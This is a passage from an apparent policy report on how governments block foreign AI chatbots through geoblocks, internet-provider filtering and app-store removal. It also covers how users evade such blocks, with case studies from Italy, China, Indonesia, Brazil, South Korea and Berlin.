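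None of the three papers measures how many people kept using ChatGPT. Their data would not show a developer who lost access but worked as fast as before, or one who got back online within an hour. The fall in output suggests that the block bound some use (b is above zero in the residual-use formula). The searches suggest that some people tried to get around the block, but the fraction who succeeded (m) remains unknown.

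The results also date from spring 2023, when ChatGPT was four months old and people in Italy had few substitutes. Kreitmeir and Raschky wrote that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but according to the release dates that Bonabi and colleagues collected, Bard reached the EU only in July 2023 and Claude reached Europe only in May 2024. Someone who loses one chatbot today can switch to a rival, which reduces the reason to evade a block. But people who have built their work around one model have more to lose from a block than anyone did in 2023.

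### Use in countries OpenAI never served

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in China, Russia or Iran, and China also restricts the service. Bao and colleagues looked for signs of ChatGPT use in scientific preprints, which researchers post online before a journal has accepted them. The preprints came from bioRxiv and medRxiv, which cover biology and medicine, and arXiv, which covers mainly computer science, physics and mathematics.

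Early versions of ChatGPT overused certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained four standard text classifiers to tell the two versions apart. Each classifier weighs all the words in an abstract and estimates the probability that ChatGPT edited it. If the average of the four estimates exceeds 50%, the abstract counts as ChatGPT-assisted. On test abstracts known to be either edited or unedited, the method was right 97% of the time for biology and medicine and 94% for arXiv.

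In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, before it had a major competitor, use did not differ significantly between permitted and restricted countries. Over the full period to March 2024, use was higher in restricted countries, by 7.9 percentage points in biology and medicine and 2.2 points on arXiv. In August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from permitted countries.

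The paper's abstract gives use as "7.7% higher" in restricted countries, which almost certainly means 7.7 percentage points. The regressions predict a yes-or-no outcome, so their coefficients are differences in points, and the coefficient is 0.077 in a version that assigns each biomedical preprint to its last author's country. About 12.6% of all preprints showed ChatGPT use by August 2023, so a relative increase of 7.7% would be only about one point, which does not fit the much larger difference between China and the permitted countries.

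The method detects only polished abstracts, so it would miss American researchers who used ChatGPT to write code but wrote their own abstracts. Researchers writing in a second language have more reason to polish their English, so use in China might have been higher still without restrictions. Bao and colleagues tested for this by comparing only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was again 2.2 points higher where ChatGPT was restricted, though these countries may differ in other ways. The training examples also came from only six prompts, and some authors may have used other models with a similar style in the later months.

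Errors in the classifier matter most for the early weeks, when few people used ChatGPT. If each arXiv preprint is assigned to the country of its first or last author, measured use in those weeks was 2.5 to 2.9 points lower in restricted countries. This gap would suggest that the restrictions worked at first, but more than half of it could come from bias in the classifier. Even before ChatGPT existed, the classifier wrongly flagged arXiv preprints from permitted countries 1.7 points more often than those from restricted countries.

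The study shows that a block lasting more than a year failed to keep use low among people with a strong motive and the skill to get round it. It does not show that blocking a service increases its use. The study ends before July 2024, when OpenAI tightened its controls by cutting off more API traffic from unsupported countries.

### Unofficial resellers

Bao and colleagues noted that a market in accounts, phone numbers and relay servers emerged soon after ChatGPT's launch. It now includes unofficial resellers, which buy access to a model in a permitted country and resell it to anyone. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, call these services shadow APIs. The customer changes one web address in a program and otherwise uses the service like the official one.

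Zhang and colleagues first examined papers accepted at two leading AI conferences in 2024. Of the 92 projects whose published code called a commercial model, 21 used at least one shadow API. The team then traced the addresses of those APIs through other code on GitHub and found 17 services and 187 research papers that used them. Most of the papers' authors worked in places such as China, where access to some models is restricted. Resellers also draw users by offering discounts and accepting payment methods that the official providers don't.

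The team then tested whether three popular resellers delivered the models they sold. It bought eight models from each and identified them by their answers to a set of test questions, a technique known as fingerprinting. In 11 of the 24 cases (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one the reseller named. Fingerprinting was right 96% of the time in a trial where the team knew which model was answering. The 46% applies to these three resellers in late 2025, and Zhang and colleagues do not extend it to the other 14.

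Two of the eight models came from DeepSeek, whose models are freely available in China. The other six came from OpenAI and Google, and for these the resellers failed in 7 of 18 cases. In four of the seven, the customer appeared to get another model from the same American company, such as GPT-5 in place of GPT-5-mini. In the other three, the answers matched those of a small Chinese open-weight model. One reseller charged the full official price for GPT-5, but its answers matched those of GLM-4-9B, which anyone can download.

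This affects how to count evasion. Suppose that 40% of the people whom a block stops turn to resellers, spread evenly over these 18 cases. If the order covers one named model, customers get that model in only 11 of the 18 cases, so m is about 0.24 instead of 0.4. If the order covers everything the company makes, 15 of the 18 cases count as evasion, and m is about 0.33. In the remaining cases, customers may think they have evaded the block when they are using a model the order doesn't cover.

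Users who turn to resellers may also be worse off. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 84% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though its fingerprint matched. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the sellers had switched off or reduced the model's reasoning to save money. People without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17 services, and four had closed by the time the paper was finished. Whoever runs such a relay can read what passes through it. A user who moves to a reseller after a halt order meant to protect personal data, such as Italy's, may therefore hand that data to an unidentified operator.

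The number of relay servers that help people in China get past American companies' regional bans is uncertain. The headline of a September article, *80,000 relay servers help users in China slip past U.S. AI region* (Markovic, 2026), gives 80,000, while the article's summary gives "over 10,800". Even the lower figure is far more than the 17 services found in the search of research code, although one service may run many servers.

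### Proxy networks and false accounts

Companies use these routes too. In September 2026 three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, accused six Chinese AI companies of using them to copy American models through distillation. According to their *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the word fragments that models process) in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024. Earlier that year, according to ASIS's *Distillation AI Systems*, a White House memo had described "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" set up to avoid detection.

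The advisory describes a grey market of proxies, known as "transfer stations", that hide where a request comes from. The companies also bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers. They spread requests over several providers and cloud services so that no provider saw the whole pattern. When a provider blocked one route, software switched to another.

These accusations come from a government with a commercial and strategic interest in the matter, and some of the traffic may have been ordinary use. Still, the methods described show the limits of the checks in the table above. A bulk subscription can have a valid card and a plausible address, and with automatic switching, closing accounts one by one interrupts the customer only briefly.

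The agencies' advice to American developers relies mainly on how users behave. According to MeriTalk, they recommended that developers better detect unusual prompts, accounts, networks and patterns of use, and subtly change the answers in cases of malicious distillation. These methods suit a campaign of millions of requests, but they would do little against a student who asks a chatbot ten questions a day through a relay, because nothing about that use looks unusual.

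### Whether blocks bind organisations more than individuals

Judging by the Italian case, a geoblock probably stops organisations more effectively than individuals. A person at home can install a VPN in minutes, while an employee may need permission. Kreitmeir and Raschky say that many companies forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices and networks, so people may use these tools mainly on private devices and home networks. In their first study, only users who listed an organisation published fewer releases.

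That comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. The probability of a release fell by 1.2 points among users with an organisation and by 0.3 points among those without, a difference of 0.9 points. The standard error of that difference is about 0.7 (calculated from the paper's rounded figures), so it could easily have arisen by chance. It also appeared in only one of four measures. The organisation listed on a GitHub profile may be a university, and listing one does not show that the person was working on an employer's network.

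The recovery is also hard to explain. If company rules had kept developers away from ChatGPT, the effect should have lasted as long as the block, but releases were back to normal after two working days. The developers may have bypassed the block from home, switched to tools such as Copilot, or managed without any. The first explanation contradicts the inference, and the other two don't show whether organisations obeyed.

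The resellers' terms are better evidence. Official channels offer companies invoices, a contract and a named legal entity. Most of the 17 unofficial services had no verifiable operator, and Zhang and colleagues found that such sellers typically take payment through an individual's account. A bank or hospital could hardly buy a critical service that way, even if its employees use such services on their phones.

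But the September advisory describes organisations that evaded blocks on a scale no individual could match. They had money, engineers and a strong commercial motive, and in China they had little to fear from breaching the American developers' terms of use. An organisation's size seems to matter less than what it risks by breaking the rules. Italian regulators and courts could act against an Italian company that defied an Italian halt order, whereas a Chinese company that breaches an American provider's terms mainly risks losing its account.

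Italy's 2023 order did not test this, because it was addressed to OpenAI, not to the companies that used ChatGPT. A government could more reasonably expect businesses to comply with a geoblock if it also prohibited them from using the service by other routes. For individuals, it would have to rely more on making those routes inconvenient, for instance by having internet providers block the traffic as well.

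## Blocking by internet providers

A government that can't make a foreign AI company turn away users in the country can order domestic internet providers to block the connection instead. The government knows who these providers are, and courts and regulators can compel them because they have networks and customers inside the country. *A Survey of Worldwide Censorship Techniques*, by Hall, Aaron and colleagues, gives this as a reason states so often act through them.

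A provider can block only what it can recognise. When someone opens a chatbot's website or app, four things happen:

1. The device asks a resolver, a server that works like a phone book, for the numerical address behind a name such as deepseek.com. Most people use their internet provider's resolver.
2. The device contacts that address.
3. The two ends set up an encrypted connection. The device's first message usually contains the name of the site in readable form.
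4. Questions and answers travel back and forth in encrypted form.

An internet provider can block access at any of these steps. The block affects both the website and any app already on people's phones, since the app must connect to the same company's servers.

### Four ways to block a service

Blocking at the first step is called DNS blocking, after the domain name system that links names to addresses. *DNS Blocking Revisited* (Aaron, 2026) explains that the provider's resolver either reports that the name does not exist, returns the address of a warning page, or does not respond. European countries already use the method against child abuse material, unlicensed gambling and copyright infringement, so their providers know how to apply it.

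DNS blocking works on whole domain names. A block on deepseek.com covers everything under that name, including the chatbot, the API and the company's email, but a provider can't use it to remove one page or feature from a larger site. It also affects only people who use a resolver that applies the block. According to Aaron, about 21% of users worldwide rely on public resolvers, such as Google's. If the same share applied in the invented country used earlier, where the app and website together carried 70% of use, b could be at most 0.79 on those two routes. If half of the people blocked then found another way to get access, residual use would be about 72%, compared with 92.5% when the government only removed the app from stores.

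Mistakes in DNS blocking can spread widely. In January 2014, a faulty configuration in China sent all requests passing through the national firewall to a single domain. Hall and colleagues describe the result as probably the largest internet outage in history. An internet industry group reported that Italy's anti-piracy system, Piracy Shield, mistakenly blocked Google Drive (Domain Name Wire, *Report urges caution on governments' use of DNS blocking*, 2025). Even a correct block can set off a security alert, because the browser can't verify that the warning page comes from the site the user asked for. Aaron warns that this teaches people to ignore such alerts.

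At the second step, an internet provider can discard all traffic to the service's numerical address. This works whichever DNS resolver the customer uses, and Hall and colleagues rate it as extremely effective. Turkey switched to this method in March 2014, after users got around a DNS block on Twitter so easily that the site became more popular.

Many services use a content delivery network, a company such as Cloudflare that keeps servers close to users and carries many customers' traffic through the same IP addresses. An internet provider that blocks one of these addresses to stop a chatbot may also cut off a bank or a newspaper. A large service can also use thousands of addresses, about as many as a provider's routers can hold on a blocklist.

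Blocking by server name, at the third step, avoids much of this damage. Because one address can host many sites, the device has to send the name of the site before the server can identify itself. A provider that reads this name can break off connections to the chatbot without blocking other sites at the same address. Hall and colleagues list eight countries that do this widely, including China, Iran, Turkey and South Korea. The provider needs more expensive equipment that looks inside the traffic, and a badly written rule can still block a popular domain by accident.

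The fourth method, traffic inspection, looks for patterns in traffic, such as the size and timing of data packets. It can often recognise the type of connection carrying an encrypted question to a chatbot, though it can't read the question. States use it mainly to find and block tools for getting around other blocks. It is among the most expensive methods, can slow the network, and can block legitimate traffic of the same kind, such as an employee's connection to the office. In 2020 Iran allowed only three types of traffic on certain connections and cut off whatever its equipment could not identify. A government that wants to stop one chatbot would rarely accept that much disruption.

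### Why new encryption hides the server name

Anyone along the route, such as an internet provider, an employer or someone spying on a café's wifi, can read the server name and see which site a person is visiting. Internet engineers regard this as a privacy leak. In March 2026 their main standards body published a way to close it, *TLS Encrypted Client Hello* (Rescorla, Oku and colleagues, 2026).

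With the new standard, the device puts one message inside another. The outer message names only the company that receives the connection, typically a delivery network. The inner message names the site the user wants, and the device encrypts this inner message with a key that the receiving company has published. The internet provider can see that the user is contacting Cloudflare, for example, but not which site behind Cloudflare the user wants.

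Rescorla and colleagues point out that this is not enough by itself, because the DNS request or the IP address may still identify the site. If the device also encrypts its DNS requests and the site shares its address with many others, the internet provider has very little information left to identify the site. An AI service that runs on its own addresses gains much less, because the internet provider can still block those addresses.

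A government then has to choose between blocking everything behind the delivery network, blocking every connection that uses the new encryption, and letting the service through. In 2020 China started blocking all connections that used an earlier version of this encryption. Few people used it then, so the block stopped little harmless traffic, but it would stop more if the new standard became common.

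A government can also send its order to the delivery network or to the company that runs a public resolver. Italy fined Cloudflare €14 million for refusing to block pirate sites on its DNS service, according to Fortune's *Indonesia, Malaysia temporarily block Grok* (2026). Cloudflare has paying customers across Europe, so Italy probably has a better chance of influencing it than it had with DeepSeek.

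### Italian providers and DeepSeek

Italian internet providers did not block DeepSeek's website in the weeks after the Garante's order. The Garante wrote to Aiip, an association of internet providers that does not include the largest ones, such as TIM, WindTre and Fastweb. According to Longo, the Garante pointed out DeepSeek's violation in the letter but did not ask for a block, which it had no power to demand. A month later, Aiip said it was willing to talk but was not blocking anything. The Garante was seeking help from the communications regulator, Agcom, and considering asking Parliament for a new law.

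Italy has the technical means to block websites through internet providers. Its laws already required providers to block sites for illegal betting and copyright infringement. Network measurements in OONI's *Italy Blocks Reproductive Health Websites* (2026) show that in February 2026 at least six providers, including several of the largest, began DNS blocking of two foreign websites that offer abortion information.

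The Garante therefore had almost no chance (q in the earlier calculation) of closing the market by itself. Three Southeast Asian governments were in a stronger position when they confronted the makers of Grok.

### The Grok blocks of January 2026

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, is available on its own website and app and inside X, Musk's social network. Around the start of 2026, users were getting it to "undress" people in photographs, including children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia followed the next day, according to the Associated Press report in Fortune, *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). The Philippines blocked it on 16 January.

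All three governments left X itself accessible. Malaysia's communications minister said the restriction covered only Grok, according to Bernama's *Obscene Content* (2026). BitPinas' *Philippines Blocks Access to Elon Musk's Grok AI* (2026) reports that the Philippine block made grok.com unreachable but left Grok available inside X, although some people using the X app got a connection error. Customers of the provider Globe who tried grok.com saw the kind of browser security alert that worries Aaron.

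Accounts differ on whether the Malaysian block covered Grok on X. Digital Policy Alert's *Communications and Multimedia Commission lifted temporary restriction on access to Grok application* (2026) describes the block as covering it, but the Guardian reported at the time that people could still use Grok there. The Guardian's version is technically plausible, because an internet provider can block part of a larger service only if that part has its own server name or address. When someone mentions Grok in a post on X and Grok replies, the provider sees only ordinary X traffic. The block therefore left people with access to the same model on the platform where many of the images were circulating, and only X could end that access.

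The blocks lasted between 5 and 22 days. The Philippines restored access after 5 days, on 21 January, according to Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026). Malaysia's restriction lasted 12 days and ended two days after a meeting with X's representatives. Indonesia restored access after 22 days, on 1 February, the date given in Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs announced conditional restoration of access* (2026).

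X at first gave Malaysia's regulator answers that the minister called inadequate and pro forma. It later confirmed to the regulator that it had put the required safeguards in place, Bernama reported. X sent Indonesia a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal rules and a procedure for handling incidents, according to ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. The Indonesian ministry said it would check whether X kept these promises and could block Grok again if it did not.

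These governments asked X for changes and offered to restore access in return, which is the kind of demand an offshore provider has most reason to accept. X was also under other pressure. It had limited image generation to paying users before Indonesia acted, and regulators in Britain and elsewhere in Europe were investigating. The timing is consistent with the blocks having hastened the written commitments, but X might have made most of the same technical changes without the blocks. These cases don't show how a provider would respond to a permanent halt, because X expected to get its users back.

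### Brazil's block of X

On 30 August 2024, the Brazilian Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes ordered internet providers to block the whole of X because it had refused to suspend certain accounts and no longer had a legal representative in the country. People who evaded the block with a VPN faced fines of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) a day.

On 18 September many Brazilians could reach X again because it had begun routing its traffic through Cloudflare. Internet providers could not block the new addresses without cutting off other companies' services. X said it had not intended to restore access. Cloudflare helped separate X's traffic from the rest, and the block worked again. An AI provider could create the same problem by changing its delivery network, and a government would need that network's cooperation to fix it.

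The court restored access to X on 8 October, after 39 days. By then X had named a representative, suspended the accounts and paid 28.6 million reais in fines (about $5 million). This was a larger concession than the Grok blocks produced, but Brazil had more leverage. X had roughly 20 million users there, and the court had also frozen the Brazilian accounts of Starlink, another of Musk's businesses. A government would have much less to seize from DeepSeek, whose chatbot is free.

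Many Brazilians moved to a rival network, Bluesky, which reported more than two million new users within about a week, most of them from Brazil. These figures do not show how many people kept using X.

A social network also differs from a chatbot in that it loses much of its value when a user's friends and readers leave, so even Brazilians who got around the block had less reason to stay. A chatbot is just as useful to someone who is the only person in the country still using it. Other things being equal, m should therefore be higher for a blocked chatbot than for a blocked social network. But someone who wants any good chatbot can switch to another without persuading friends to move.

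### Blocking one site or many

Research on film and music piracy offers better measurements of what people do when a site is blocked. British courts ordered the large internet providers to block The Pirate Bay in 2012, 19 more piracy sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) used web browsing records to compare people who had visited the blocked sites with people who had not.

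Blocking only The Pirate Bay sent its visitors to other piracy sites and to VPN sites, and did not increase the use of legal sites. When courts ordered 53 sites blocked at once, people pirated less and used legal subscription services 7 to 12% more. The 2013 blocks had similar results. The larger blocks made piracy more trouble, though not impossible, and some people decided that a subscription was easier. Bao and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from other piracy research, which suggests that restrictions may discourage casual users even if they don't stop determined ones.

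Blocking one service may be more effective against a closed model such as Grok than the Pirate Bay result suggests, because the Pirate Bay's visitors could find the same films on other sites. A closed model is available in fewer places, and users who switch to another company's chatbot have stopped using the model the government wanted to halt.

Like a pirated film, an open-weight model can be available from many sites at once. If a government blocked DeepSeek's own website, people could still use the same model through one of the many inference hosts that offer it. To match the effect of the 2014 blocks, the government would have to act against many of these hosts together. Some are domestic companies with other lawful business, so blocking their websites would do far more damage than blocking a piracy site. Ordering those companies to drop the model would make more sense.

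The British study also covered home entertainment, where a paid alternative costs a few pounds a month. A company that has built on one model would pay far more to switch, so inconvenience alone may not be enough to change its behaviour.

### China's blocks on foreign AI services

China has blocked foreign chatbots for longer and more thoroughly than any of these countries. In March and April 2024, Berger and Shavitt queried nearly 125,000 DNS resolvers in mainland China for the addresses of 61 AI websites (*Measuring DNS Censorship of Generative AI Platforms*, 2024). They found 14 that China was blocking or probably blocking. For nine of them, including ChatGPT, Character.AI and the model hub Hugging Face, 97 to 98% of the answers were wrong. Many of the false addresses belonged to Western companies such as Facebook and Dropbox. For the other five, most requests timed out because of how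 the measuring system was set up, but nearly all the rest also returned wrong answers.

In Hong Kong and Macao, which have separate legal systems, under 0.5% of resolvers gave wrong answers for ChatGPT. Russia also differed from the mainland. Some Russian networks blocked Meta's Llama site, while others, including the large provider Rostelecom, gave the right address. A national order can thus have a different b for each internet provider's customers. Blocking in mainland China is more uniform because the firewall examines requests in transit and injects false answers, so the block does not depend on each resolver's operator to carry it out.

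China also blocked two sites, Poe and LMSYS's chatbot arena, that let people use several companies' models, including ChatGPT. Otherwise, people could have used ChatGPT through these sites without contacting OpenAI's blocked address. But Berger and Shavitt found no DNS blocking of Claude, Google's Bard or the image generator Midjourney, and they could not explain why China treated similar services differently. Availability does not explain why ChatGPT was blocked and the other two chatbots were not, because neither OpenAI, Google nor Anthropic offered its chatbot in China. The study tested only DNS, so China may have blocked some of these services by IP address or server name.

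Use may have fallen by less than 97% even though 97% of requests got a wrong answer. ChatGPT's traces in Chinese scientific preprints, described earlier, come from a period when both OpenAI and the Chinese state were restricting access. Habib, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China*, surveyed 1,667 people and found that over half used "airports", paid subscription services for getting past the firewall. They counted 3,431 active services of this kind. Customers named access to services such as ChatGPT and Netflix as one of the attractions. The survey result can't be applied to the whole population, because people who answer a survey on this subject may be more likely than others to use such services. Still, thousands of sellers could hardly stay in business without many customers.

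China's experience may overstate how much evasion another country would face. Chinese scientists were using ChatGPT heavily before Baidu's Ernie Bot, the first major Chinese chatbot, opened to the general public at the end of August 2023. Until then, they had no good legal substitute. Someone in Italy who lost access to DeepSeek today would have several legal substitutes. But Italy lacks a national firewall and would have to rely on separate internet providers to block the service, as Russia does, so the block itself would probably let more traffic through.

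## Removal from app stores

Apple and Google run the stores from which most people outside China install apps on their phones. Unlike DeepSeek, both have offices, staff and bank accounts in most countries that might want an AI system stopped. A government that can't reach an offshore provider can therefore ask Apple and Google to stop distributing its app.

### What removal leaves in place

A store assigns each account to a country, largely based on the user's billing details. To remove an app in one country, it hides the app from accounts set to that country and blocks them from installing it. Accounts set to other countries keep access. When DeepSeek's app was removed from the South Korean stores in February 2025, people with overseas store accounts could still download it, according to The Korea Daily's *Korea suspends DeepSeek app downloads over user data transfer to ByteDance* (2025).

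As in Italy, the app stays on phones that already have it. When Apple took TikTok off its US store in January 2025, it told users that the app would stay on their phones, but that they could not update it, download it again after deleting it or move it to a new phone. An app without updates keeps working until its maker changes the servers in a way the old version can't handle. A maker that wants to keep its users will try to avoid such changes.

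Removing an app from a store doesn't affect the chatbot's website or API. Android users can also install an app from a file on the maker's website, known as sideloading. Apple has generally prevented this on iPhones, although EU law has required it to admit rival app stores since March 2024. If the model is open-weight, the store may also carry other companies' apps that offer it. In January 2025, Perplexity, an American AI search company, added DeepSeek's R1 to its app and ran the model on servers outside China.

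Removal therefore mainly affects people who have not installed the app yet. Existing users already have it, so b (the fraction of use the order binds) starts near zero and rises as people replace their phones. If people replace their phones every three years, at a steady rate, and cannot transfer the app to the new phone, the order binds about 6% of app use after ten weeks. Reaching the 30% assumed in the earlier invented example would take about eleven months.

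The residual-use formula leaves out growth, which a removal stops first. For an app that was gaining users quickly, the lost growth could matter more than any effect on existing users.

### South Korea's suspension of DeepSeek

DeepSeek launched its service in South Korea in mid-January 2025. On 31 January the country's data protection regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC), sent questions to the company's headquarters and began its own tests. On 10 February DeepSeek appointed a local agent, the law firm Bae, Kim & Lee, and then admitted it had paid too little attention to Korean law. The PIPC had found that user data was going to ByteDance, TikTok's Chinese parent company. The regulator recommended that DeepSeek suspend the service while it fixed the problems, and DeepSeek withdrew the app from the Korean stores at 6 pm on 15 February, according to The Asia Business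 Daily's *DeepSeek App New Downloads Suspended* (2025).

The recommendation was not binding, so it was not strictly a halt order. The Korea Times' *Korean DeepSeek users' data sent to ByteDance* reported that the PIPC believed this was the first time DeepSeek had voluntarily suspended its service. However, DeepSeek had told Italy's regulator in January that it had withdrawn its app from Italian app stores.

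Only new downloads stopped. People who had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open to everyone. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek App 'New Downloads' Suspended... Excessive Personal Data Collection Confirmed* reports that Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said the company had no appropriate way to deal with copies already on phones and the nature of the internet made blocking not easy. The first claim is doubtful, because DeepSeek could have refused requests from South Korean internet addresses, as OpenAI refused Italian ones in 2023. A better reason for restraint was that a full ban might be controversial before the PIPC had established whether DeepSeek was at fault.

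The suspension did not apply to existing users, so it didn't stop the practice that had prompted it. DeepSeek was sending everything users typed to Volcano, a cloud company affiliated with ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user experience, and the PIPC replied that this did not require sending whole prompts. According to RFA's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), the transfers stopped on 10 April, 54 days after the app left the stores. In the meantime, the PIPC could only advise existing users not to type in personal information.

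The suspension was more effective at getting DeepSeek to change its practices. While it lasted, DeepSeek let users opt out of having their prompts used for training, rewrote its privacy policy and added age checks. It also deleted a clause about collecting users' typing rhythms, which it said it had never collected. On 24 April the PIPC published its findings and recommended that DeepSeek secure a legal basis for sending data abroad, delete the prompts it had already passed to Volcano and publish a privacy policy in Korean. According to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025), such a recommendation isn't binding at first, but if the company accepts it within ten days, it has the force of a correction order and the company has 60 days to report on what it has done.

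DeepSeek's app returned to both stores on 28 April, after 72 days, with a Korean privacy policy that let users refuse to have their data transferred abroad. The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* described DeepSeek's compliance as partial and reported that the PIPC had not yet been able to confirm that the old prompts had been deleted. Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued investigation finding on DeepSeek* (2025) lists the case as concluded in November 2025. DeepSeek kept its Korean market by making fairly easy changes, much as it later did with Italy's competition authority.

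### What happened to use in South Korea

DeepSeek lost many of its South Korean users before the suspension began. Korea Economic Daily's *Privacy Concerns... China's DeepSeek Usage Plummets Amid Warnings* gives estimates from Mobile Index, a service that tracks app use:

| Date in 2025 | Daily users of the app | New installs that day |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January | 191,556 | 171,257 |
| 29 January | 132,781 | 67,664 |
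| 4 February | 74,688 | 20,452 |

Within a week, new installs fell by 88% and daily users by 61%, while anyone could still download the app. The peak came during the Lunar New Year holiday, when DeepSeek was in the news around the world, and many people probably tried it once out of curiosity. Warnings also had an effect, though it is hard to separate from the effect of fading novelty. On 4 February the interior ministry told central ministries and regional governments to be careful with generative AI. Around the same time, several ministries, the four largest banking groups and companies such as Hyundai barred their staff from using DeepSeek.

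Without the suspension, the app would have had almost 1.5 million more installs over the 72 days if people had kept installing it at the 4 February rate, but only about 40,000 more if installs had kept falling by 12% a day, as they did between 3 and 4 February. The fall would probably have slowed at some point, so the likely number lies between these two figures. Many of these additional users would have opened the app only once.

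Estimates of how many people used DeepSeek disagree too, so only figures from the same firm are safe to compare. WiseApp, another firm that tracks apps, counted 1.21 million weekly users in the fourth week of January, second only to ChatGPT. That is hard to reconcile with Mobile Index's figures, which would add up to only 1.34 million users even if every day of a week had matched the peak and nobody had used the app on more than one day. The PIPC estimated about 50,000 daily users over the month before the suspension and said that the transfers might have affected 1.5 million people. The second number is the first multiplied by 30 days, so it may count each daily user 30 times.

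WiseApp's figures show a large and lasting fall in DeepSeek's use. In the week of 3 to 9 March, during the suspension, DeepSeek was not among the three most used AI apps in any age group under 60, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Generative AI Floods the Market... 'ChatGPT' Remains Unrivaled*. In November 2025, seven months after its return, it had 270,000 monthly users, compared with ChatGPT's 21.62 million, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Koreans' Favorite Generative AI Apps* (2025). Weekly users cannot outnumber monthly users, so weekly use had dropped by at least 78% since January. In April 2026 DeepSeek still ranked below an app with 930,000 users, according to Financial News (2026).

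The suspension can't directly explain low use in November, because anyone had been able to install the app since April. It may have contributed indirectly by keeping DeepSeek out of the stores while many South Koreans were settling on a chatbot. The evidence that users moved to ChatGPT because of the suspension is weak. The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads* reports that ChatGPT's daily users rose from 760,766 on 16 February to 855,979 two days later. But 16 February was a Sunday, and many people use chatbots mainly for work or study. ChatGPT's weekly users had also been rising since January.

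China provides a rough comparison because DeepSeek's app stayed in app stores there. In the second quarter of 2025, its downloads fell by 72% but its users by only 9%, according to figures from the analytics firm QuestMobile in KrASIA's *DeepSeek chatbot loses ground in China* (2025). Evidently, a fashionable app's downloads can collapse without government action, and most of its users can still stay. South Korea's much larger loss of users suggests that something besides fading novelty contributed, possibly the suspension, the official warnings or the easy access to ChatGPT, which OpenAI doesn't offer in China.

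### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

DeepSeek agreed to withdraw its app from stores in South Korea, but not in Germany. On 6 May 2025 Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked the company to stop sending German users' data to China, meet the legal conditions for sending it, or remove the app from German stores. DeepSeek refused. On 27 June Kamp tried to have the app removed by reporting it to Apple and Google as illegal content, according to the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information's *Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection notifies Apple and Google in Germany* (2025).

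The legal theory combines two EU laws:

1. The GDPR applies to DeepSeek because the company offers its app in the German stores, with a description and menus in German.
2. Under the GDPR, personal data may go to a country outside the EU if the EU has recognised that country's data protection as adequate. It has not recognised China's.
3. Without that recognition, Article 46 requires safeguards that give the data equivalent protection. DeepSeek could not show that it had them. Kamp pointed to the Chinese authorities' extensive rights of access and to the lack of effective legal remedies for users.
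4. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, defines illegal content broadly enough to include material connected with an unlawful service. On this reading, the app itself is illegal content.
5. Article 16 of the DSA requires platforms to let anyone report illegal content, and Kamp used this procedure.

Because anyone can send an Article 16 notice, one from a regulator has no special force. The store must examine it promptly and carefully but can decide to leave the app up. Leaving it up carries some risk, because a platform that knows about illegal content and does nothing can lose its protection from liability. However, a notice establishes that knowledge only if a diligent company could recognise the illegality without a detailed legal examination. An image of child abuse would meet this test, but a dispute over safeguards for data in China probably would not.

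Google said in August that it did not intend to remove the app, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*. Apple had also refused by the end of the year, according to *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of Kamp's office, the Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit. The office planned to complain under Article 20 of the DSA, which has the stores review their own decisions. If that failed, it could take the case to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21, but such a body cannot impose a binding settlement. At the time of the report, neither store had removed the app in response to the notice, and neither of these further steps could force them to.

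The legal scholar Theodore Christakis thinks Kamp chose the wrong legal procedure. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* summarises his objections. He argues that app stores should not have to judge complicated privacy disputes, and that if they did, an app might be removed in one EU country but remain available in another because of non-binding notices. Christakis would use the GDPR's own procedures against companies that cooperate or have a base in the EU. Against other companies, he would allow a formal order under Article 9 of the DSA as a last resort, because a store must respond to such an order and can challenge it in court.

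The other objection is that DeepSeek may not be making "transfers" in the legal sense. Under the EU regulators' own guidelines, a foreign company that collects data directly from someone in Europe does not transfer it. Other parts of the GDPR might still forbid what DeepSeek does.

Kamp's office has a partial answer to the second objection. Its complaint refers to data that DeepSeek passes to other Chinese companies for processing on its behalf, and the same guidelines do count it as a transfer when a company subject to the GDPR sends data to a separate company outside the EU. South Korea's findings about Volcano describe this kind of arrangement. But the answer doesn't cover data that DeepSeek keeps on its own servers, so DeepSeek might avoid this particular charge by doing all the processing itself.

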